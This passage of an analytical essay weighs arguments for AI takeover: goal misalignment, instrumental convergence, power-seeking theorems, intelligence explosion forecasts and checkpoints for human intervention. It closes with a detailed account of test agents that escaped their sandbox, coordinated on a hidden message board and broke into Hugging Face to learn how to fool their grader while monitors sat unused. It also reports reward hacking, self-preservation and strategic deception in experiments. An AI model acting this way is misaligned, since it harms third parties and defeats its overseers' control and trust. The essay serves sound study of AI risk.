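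The argument relies heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection had, in effect, one simple criterion, leaving descendants, but people came to want many things rather than descendants above all else. One of these was sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar proxies, which match the intended goal while the system is weak and stop matching it once the system has new options. It concedes that deep learning is much less random than evolution, but argues that both find simple solutions first and then build on them.

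In MIRI's view, more training of the same sort might not help, because it rewards behaviour without establishing what causes it. Teaching a tiger not to attack its trainer does not make it care about the trainer. A system that intended to take power when it could would also have good reason to behave well until then. Some models have already deceived their evaluators in experiments. Developers can safely test a system only in situations where it has no real chance of taking over.

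Thorstad thinks this underrates modern systems, because most of the standard examples of wrong goals come from very simple agents, and language models understand human instructions far better. He tests this on a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone alive tumours to test millions of drugs at once. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, the model refused, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm.

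This weakens Russell's story, which depends on a machine that takes its instructions completely literally. It is weaker evidence about inner alignment because, as MIRI points out, a system can answer an ethics test as its developers want without having the values it describes. GPT-4o's answer shows that it knew what people would want, but the worry is that a system could know this and still pursue something else.

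Grace asks how closely an AI's goals would have to match human values. People disagree, so there is a range of acceptable values, and a system trained on enough human examples might end up with values in that range. A popular opposing argument is that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose, which a child working from memory might do but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever do.

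The comparison works for small errors in learning. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands it is in training and pretends to have the intended goal. Its real goal could be almost anything, and more examples of human values would only make it better at pretending. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether training produces such systems, which is an empirical question.

Some misalignment is nearly certain and need not matter. Thorstad's example is a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goals technically conflict with what people want, but nobody would lose control of anything important as a result. The takeover argument depends on a conflict serious enough that the system would be willing to remove people from power to achieve its goals.

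### Why power is useful for most goals

Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's idea that the same few intermediate goals are useful for very different final goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. These intermediate goals usually include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources. For instance, an AI that wants to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers, and money could also help an AI with almost any other goal.

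Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch the coffee. It cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from reaching the switch. Similarly, an AI with the goal of making paperclips has a reason not to let its developers change that goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people fear AI because they project their own nature onto it. People and other animals evolved an instinct for survival, and some evolved a drive to dominate, but machines did not evolve this way. In an early research agenda, MIRI agreed that artificial agents would not automatically develop a lust for power, but added that they would not automatically develop a human sense of fairness or compassion either. The standard reply to LeCun and Zador is that even a coffee machine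 could have a reason to resist interference, without any instinct or fear of death, if it had a goal and could see that someone was about to interfere with it.

LeCun's point still has some merit, because an instrumental reason is only as strong as the goal behind it. A machine whose goal is to get one cup of coffee in the next ten minutes has some reason to stop people from switching it off during that time, but very little reason to take over an electricity grid. Grace notes that goals that are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future do not lead to a general interest in control.

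Gallow distinguishes whether power would be useful from whether it makes sense to pursue it, a distinction that discussions of instrumental convergence often overlook. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he does not try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk quickly would be foolish to accumulate resources first, because that would delay the milk. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power with very little sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so nobody can call the sacrifice small without assuming something about the agent's desires.

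Thorstad also questions how far agents would go to gain power. He could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he knew he would get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The takeover argument requires agents that would pursue power until humanity permanently lost its own. Carlsmith's influential *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is more careful than simpler versions of the argument, since it attributes the incentive to seek power to agents whose objectives are already problematic. Its argument about power therefore depends on showing that AI systems would have such objectives.

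### A theorem about staying switched on

Several researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking follows from very few assumptions. The best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), studies agents that move between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. The paper shows that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

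Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others, A, B and C. It can never leave an end state once it gets there. The reward of each end state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The agent knows the rewards and maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so it goes to the end state with the highest reward.

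Since the four rewards are draws from one distribution, each end state has the same chance of having the highest:

P(shutdown is optimal) = 1/4

P(staying on is optimal) = 3/4

If staying on led to n end states, shutting down led to one, and each was equally likely to be the best, the probability that the best one required staying on would be n/(n + 1). With 99 end states it would be 99 percent. The probability is high because staying on leads to more end states, and it doesn't depend on the system having fear, ambition or a wish to survive.

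The theorem also holds without random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown receives the highest reward in six of these, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this count, in which "most" means most rearrangements of any given set of rewards. They illustrate it with Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game reaches one final state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

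Turner and colleagues also define power as the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from a given position across many possible reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state in the small case has a power of 1/2 and the position with three choices has a power of 3/4. Power in this sense means having good options, and it does not have to come at anyone else's expense. They say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek power would disempower others. Their suggestion that such agents would accumulate resources to other agents' detriment is a conjecture.

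### Why the theorem says little about trained systems

The probability of 3/4 depends on treating every arrangement of rewards as equally likely, but developers do not choose rewards at random. Thorstad gives the example of a person who can either help an old woman across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, but that does not show that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour a crime, without making the person any more dangerous. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

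Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how one counts states. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a group of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has four states in the small case, the best of the seven end states lies there with probability 4/7, so most reward functions now favour a kind of shutdown. Adding such states is not a plausible way to solve the problem, because a sensible agent would treat them all as much the same. But that makes counting end states a poor guide to behaviour, which weakens the original result too.

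Later work relaxed the assumption that agents act optimally. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extended the result to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies it to trained systems "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". This is a demanding condition, and the agent that hoarded keys did not meet it, because it was not optimising the reward its trainers had given it. Even if a system optimises its reward, a tendency that holds across most possible rewards may not hold for the one its developers chose.

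Gallow criticises the instrumental convergence thesis on different grounds. He grants that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, such an AI is equally likely to prefer either. Across a series of choices, he finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and choosing options that allow more choices later. The small case is an example of the last bias. But Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving one's abilities, and he concludes that the thesis is "mostly false".

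He also argues that a bias towards options that leave more choices later is not a bias towards survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. Far more of its possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will often prefer to pull the trigger.

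Bales and colleagues point out, however, that Gallow's result, like the theorem, assumes random desires, while a real system's goals will reflect its training and its developers' intentions. Both results are therefore weak evidence about whether a particular trained agent would seek resources.

Tarsney defends a narrower version of instrumental convergence. An agent that keeps running can usually still choose to do nothing, so it has the option shutdown would have given it, plus others. Survival is therefore at least as good as shutdown for any goal, provided it requires no sacrifice. Real choices involve trade-offs, though, and it is often impossible to tell which of two positions gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. This is because an agent that is content with almost any outcome mostly needs the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please needs the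 power to bring about a few rare outcomes.

The exception is near-absolute power. Whatever its goals, an agent would be better off being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty than in almost any other position, and it might accept large sacrifices or risks to get there. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts the behaviour of an ordinary coding agent poorly, but works rather better for a superintelligence with a real chance of taking over. Whether any AI would have such a chance is a separate question. Tarsney's result also assumes that the agent is a maximiser, and an agent's goals could count against the act of seizing power itself, much as Thorstad refuses to rob a bank.

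### Which premises depend on training

The premise about agents is strong because developers build them deliberately and have commercial reasons to continue. It is weaker if "agent" means a system that maximises a single measure without limit. The claim that power would be useful for most goals is also strong, and LeCun's point about instincts does not address it. Orthogonality is convincing as a claim about what is possible, so intelligence alone cannot be relied on to make a system safe.

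These arguments cannot establish that a particular trained system would have goals far enough from human ones, and pursue them single-mindedly enough, to take control away from people. MIRI has good reasons for thinking that current training cannot guarantee otherwise. But its own conclusion is much stronger: that a superintelligence built with today's methods would very likely have the wrong goals. Supporting that conclusion requires evidence about what training produces, and neither the evolution of human tastes nor a count of possible reward functions is a good substitute.

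## Whether superior intelligence would be enough to take power

Besides badly wrong goals, the takeover argument depends on people building AI systems more capable than themselves, and on those systems being able to take power and keep it. Evidence that people will build such systems grew a great deal during 2026. There is much less evidence about whether the systems could take and keep power, and much of the dispute over that question concerns things other than intelligence.

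### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to start an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Bostrom later wrote about. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

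Good identified a feedback loop but did not show how strong it would be. A better designer works faster, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. A simple model sets these two effects against each other. Suppose that an AI twice as capable does research twice as fast, and that each doubling of capability takes *f* times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, then

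months for doubling *n* = 12 × (*f* ÷ 2)ⁿ⁻¹

| Assumption | Months for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes less work (*f* = 0.8) | 12, 4.8, 1.9, 0.8 | Explosion within 20 months |
| Each takes somewhat more work (*f* = 1.5) | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Explosion within 48 months |
| Each takes twice the work (*f* = 2) | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| Each takes three times the work (*f* = 3) | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows |
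| *f* = 1.5, but AI cannot speed up half of the research | 12, 13.5, 16.9, 22.8 | Progress slows |

When *f* is 1.5, progress accelerates even though each improvement is harder to find than the last, because the AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. The growing scarcity of good ideas would slow progress only if each doubling took more than twice as much work as the one before. No real process can double for ever, so an "explosion" in this model means a rapid climb to some ceiling, and the model doesn't show how high that ceiling is.

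A good objection to an intelligence explosion is that AI research requires experiments, which take computing time however clever their designer is. If half of the original research time went on waiting for results, even an infinitely fast thinker could only double the pace. The explosion would then stall unless someone also supplied far more hardware.

People could also reach superintelligence through decades of ordinary progress, without an intelligence explosion. The speed matters more for what happens afterwards, because rapid progress would leave governments less time to react and could put one developer far ahead of the rest.

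### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached a time horizon of about 27 hours.

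METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear measures of success, and the people it timed were new to them, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for 27 hours. The trend looks reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

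However, equal multiples of task length do not represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was therefore less impressive than it looked on METR's chart. The recent doublings came after that easier stretch, so this finding does not account for them.

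Progress on another measure has sped up even more sharply. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. OpenAI measured loss on one collection of its own code, and a fall in loss does not translate directly into any particular ability.

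The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be superintelligence or something very close to it.

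Their biggest source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

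Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. But if METR is right about Anthropic, the part of progress that AI drives is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but later doubted them. The main objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, as any sensible company would if AI had made them more productive. The extra computing power could explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help did. Tadepalli also distrusts informal staff polls in which the reported speed-up reached twelvefold. Even a sevenfold speed-up would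 imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times, though the researchers were comparing new models with an older one rather than with no AI.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the two companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. AI may be improving quickly on both benchmark tasks and office work, but forecasts that apply the benchmark trend directly to office work will be far too early.

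### The papers that reviewers rejected

Tadepalli also doubts whether an AI that excels at AI research would go on to excel at everything else. Several experiments suggest that AI may not yet do AI research very well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents write papers on two topics taken from unpublished conference submissions, so that the agents could not look up the answers. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the agents had six days, unrestricted internet access and a budget of about $3,000 for model use, and spent less than half of it.

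The researchers who wrote the original submissions reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that one agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal existed. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers were judging attempts at their own projects, but larger tests have had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes 135 papers that nine agents wrote as follow-ups to work by scientists at US national laboratories. None met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because they claimed work the agents had not done or reported numbers that contradicted the agents' own records.

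These failures are easy to miss. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 117 computer science papers. Judged on the manuscript alone, the best agent's papers matched the average human submission to a major conference, yet none of the 117 met the acceptance standard of a top venue.

Newer models do not seem to have closed the gap, though they might do better than the models used in most of these tests, which date from the first half of 2026. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) summarises a twelve-week study in which 936 agents produced 936 studies, which raters scored above recent human preprints for rigour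 but below them for novelty and significance. The same newsletter describes mathematicians organising to make sense of a computer-checked AI proof that no one yet understands. AI is already far ahead of people on some problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is well behind them at deciding which problems are worth the effort.

AI may still be able to speed up its own development. Much of AI research is unusually easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a change to a training method lowers the loss. A company could automate that part even if its agents never wrote a good paper. The rejected papers are stronger evidence against a quick jump from automated AI research to superiority in politics, military strategy or business, where feedback is slow and people often disagree about how to measure success.

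It therefore looks plausible, and more so than a year ago, that people will build superintelligence, but the timing remains very uncertain. Some people expect the later steps toward loss of control to follow quickly. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could be in a position to take over within 6 to 12 months, which is a prediction about AI's power as well as its capability.

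### What would make an advantage decisive

To take power, an AI would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. A lead can be substantial and still fall far short of this. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not come to rule the world. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet Union had an enormous army, and many Americans would not have wanted to use the monopoly in that way.

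An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. If capability doubles every 12 months, a rival six months behind stays half a doubling behind. But if doublings speed up as they do in the model when *f* is 1.5, the same rival is almost three doublings behind by the end of the leader's eighth doubling, which makes the leader about seven times as capable.

Leads can also shrink, though. Tadepalli had counted Google DeepMind out of the race, but its public models caught up within about six months. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. The companies' unreleased models may be further apart than their public ones, so neither point rules out one developer pulling far ahead.

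A capable AI would also need some way to turn its abilities into power. It would start with advantages in speed and numbers. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and a developer that has trained one model can run as many copies as its hardware allows, creating the equivalent of a large organisation without recruiting anyone. But thinking faster does not speed up physical processes such as concrete setting, and every copy runs on a chip that someone owns.

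A superintelligence could use money and persuasion to act through people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it could trade profitably on financial markets and sway public opinion with highly persuasive content. The paper infers these abilities from the definition of superintelligence, which does not show how much persuasion can achieve. Many people will not change their minds on some subjects however good the arguments are, and a bank or a court can freeze assets.

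Control of infrastructure would give an AI more direct leverage, since whoever runs the computers behind electricity, payments and communications can threaten to shut those services down. An AI might break into the computers, as in Amodei's warning about the internet, or people might hand over control for convenience. A council that cannot switch off its food system without starving the city has already given that system leverage over it, which a system with its own goals could use.

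### Norman and Spanish conquests

People who fear an AI takeover often cite cases in which small forces conquered large societies. William of Normandy crossed the Channel in 1066 with perhaps 7,000 men and took a kingdom of well over a million people. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men.

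None of the conquerors was noticeably cleverer than the people they defeated. The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, and all three expeditions had help or luck. Most of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan consisted of Cortés's indigenous allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, long-standing enemies of the Aztecs. Smallpox had swept through the city the year before. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. Harold had defeated a Norwegian invasion in Yorkshire less than three weeks before he faced William at Hastings.

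Some of this would carry over to AI. Companies and states are rivals, and some people would help an AI that promised them an advantage over their enemies, as the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés. Central institutions would also make it easier for an AI to take power. The Normans could rule England through its existing taxes and local courts once they had taken the crown, whereas the Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture, held out against Spain for centuries. A society that ran everything through a few computer networks would be more like England.

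Smallpox helped the Spanish conquer the Aztecs, and it has no natural counterpart in the case of AI. The Spanish also had a home base that the Aztecs could not reach, whereas an AI's data centres are in countries whose governments can cut the power, at least while those governments know where the machines are and can manage without them.

Famous conquests such as Cortés's are the ones that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with the same kind of weapons as Cortés and marched inland with about 300 men. Four members of the expedition survived to reach Mexico. The successful conquests are a fair warning that a small, better-equipped force can win without anything like superintelligence, but they aren't evidence that it usually does.

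### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that discussions of superintelligence conflate capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is the ability to change its environment. Power depends on the access, resources and authority that people allow the system. The same model has little power if it only makes suggestions to a bank clerk, but a great deal if it can move the bank's money itself.

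On this view people can let AI become much more capable while restricting its power. Narayanan and Kapoor picture a world with very advanced AI in which people and organisations remain in control, and in which a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. They reject sudden-takeoff scenarios and consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They expect large economic effects to take decades, since businesses have to build products around a new technology and then reorganise themselves to use them. (In a 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani they take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence.)

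The distinction between capability and power exposes a gap in the takeover argument, since greater intelligence does not automatically give a system control over people. Even the best chess program cannot win with only a king. But capability is also a means of gaining power. A system that can find a flaw in a bank's software may not need the bank's permission to get in, and if a system earns good returns as an adviser, its clients will soon offer it direct access to their money. Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore depends on people restricting access even when granting it would be profitable.

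### Points at which people could intervene

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a related argument from several critics of extinction warnings. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to switch it off. They could refuse at each of these checkpoints. Steven Pinker's advice about a tamper-proof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would rely on people for energy and chips, so it would have reason to preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

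If five checkpoints each had an even chance of stopping a takeover, independently of the others, an attempt would get past all five only about 3 percent of the time. Several checkpoints could therefore make a takeover unlikely, but their chances of stopping one are probably not independent. Commercial pressure or an AI that hid its abilities could weaken every checkpoint at once.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint after the arrival of superintelligence would hold. Such a system could acquire resources without permission, break into military networks, copy itself to many places and prepare for an attempted shutdown. This is persuasive for a system that has had time to prepare unobserved, but less so for one that people watch from the start, because a system that plans better than people may still have no good plan available. Richards's point about dependence holds only until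 machines can do the work, a limit Butler saw in his own version, and it gives the AI no reason to leave people in charge.

The checkpoints before superintelligence look more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system and then agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised developers. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, no leading company joined. Amodei's call for a slowdown suggests attitudes have since shifted, but if one company stops alone, its competitors can still carry on.

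Competition also pushes companies and governments to give AI systems more access. Suppose two freight companies use the same AI, and one lets it sign contracts overnight while the other requires a manager to approve them in the morning. If the overnight contracts are mostly good, the cautious company loses customers until it drops the rule. The AI then has power over freight that neither manager decided to give it. A law requiring human approval at both companies could prevent this, but governments compete too, and a country may fear that its rival's army or industry will act without waiting for approval.

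### One dominant AI and many competing ones

The checkpoints argument usually concerns a single superintelligence facing humanity. If one AI gained a decisive strategic advantage, people's future would depend on its goals. People could not appeal to a rival or wait for one to overtake it, and the arrangement would last as long as the AI wanted. It might treat people well, but they could not make it do so.

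If many AIs had similar abilities, none could seize everything alone. One company's system might expose another's attempt to break out, and people could withhold computing power from the worst-behaved systems. This is the more hopeful case, but it depends on the systems being different. A million copies of one model may share the same goals and flaws, and so behave much like a single AI. Even systems with different goals might find it easier to bargain with each other than to fight, if together they could gain control of resources people now hold. Rival European powers bargained in this way at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed rules for dividing up Africa without any African ruler taking part.

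Competition could also harm people without any such agreement. Each AI, or each owner, might have to take more land, energy and authority away from people to keep up with the others, and none could stop the process by holding back alone. A war between AI systems might be worse for bystanders than a victory by either side.

How people fared among several powerful AIs would depend largely on whether they still had something the AIs needed or could still harm the AIs. Even that might protect people only for a time. Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans' soldiers, and their descendants kept certain privileges under Spanish rule for generations, but Tlaxcala never regained its independence.

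## What AI systems have done so far

Researchers can test existing AI systems for several of the abilities and tendencies a takeover would require, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Almost all the evidence for them came from experiments until July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests.

### Nineteen studies of eight properties

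*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the quality of 19 experimental studies. It took eight properties from the theoretical literature that might help an AI system escape control. It then assessed whether each study measured the property it claimed to (construct validity), covered the whole property (content validity), and produced a result that would hold outside the experiment (external validity).

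Three of the researchers independently scored each study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on all three counts, and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Mostly "proceed with caution" scores made it weak evidence for or against the property, and only a majority of "reasonable" scores made it strong. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 ratings in all.

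| Property | Meaning | Ratings for / against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting independently toward a goal | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself without help | 1 / 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
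| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how it is scored | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to gain something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible |

In a 2024 reward-hacking experiment, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to cheat at. When the models were then given a chance to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward, they did so in fewer than 1 percent of trials, although they had never been trained to do it. Neither training them not to cheat on the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The experiment shows that cheating can spread from small cases to serious ones, but no developer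 would deliberately train a commercial model this way, and the experiment can't establish how often the same thing would happen by accident.

The evidence on self-preservation is similarly ambiguous. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in staged crises in which they faced being shut down. Some models acted to prevent it, but the scenarios left harmful action as the only way for a model to keep its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given.

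Overall, Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible". They use the phrase to grade the evidence rather than to estimate a probability, so the danger could be large or small. They also don't claim that a system with all eight properties would escape control, since nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine. The evidence was weak even though they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

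The verdicts also depend on how strict the raters are. More generous raters would rate agency and strategic deception "highly plausible". Situational awareness could be rated either way, because a model that recognises a test may only have memorised test questions from its training data.

The review's biggest limitation is that it only covers systems released up to mid-2025. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that models can complete has grown more than tenfold since then. None of the studies scored "reasonable" on external validity, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research may never achieve this for the most dangerous properties. For example, a researcher could hardly let an agent target a real company to see whether it would break in, although several AI companies accidentally let agents target real companies in 2026.

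### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret answer called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI (2026) explained two weeks later that it had turned off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability.

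The agents found previously unknown flaws in software they shared, which gave them access to the internet and a place to leave messages for one another. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did next. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

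Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. The investigators cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags another way. But they had also read the published paper describing the test, and from it they concluded that a grader would check their records and fail anyone who had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, in the hope of fooling it. (OpenAI's first statement had said they were after the answers.)

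OpenAI's version of the test did not include the grader the agents expected. It checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting what they had, and breaking into a company did not improve their scores.

The reasoning the agents wrote as they worked shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90 percent of those active on the board at the time joined the attack anyway. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

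OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to a training run that contributed to the research model. Complex forms of cheating became more common during that run, and training then reinforced them. This resembles the Denison experiment, except that nobody set it up on purpose. OpenAI also thinks the secret communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together.

The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once, and the investigators think an outside process shut them down before they had finished. Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion, locked out the rest the next day. Other agents carried on inside OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face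 repaired the flaws, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, though the agents had obtained some private data.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the agents' forbidden internet access later that month. But the people who handled an outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. They rebuilt the affected software, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed.

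OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company could have stopped the agents at any time, but it lacked the warning that it needed to. Wiener compared this kind of failure to ataxia.

The independent investigation also has weaknesses. OpenAI could redact the findings, and the investigators could not query the research model. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not sure they would have noticed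 if it had.

### Break-ins at other companies' tests

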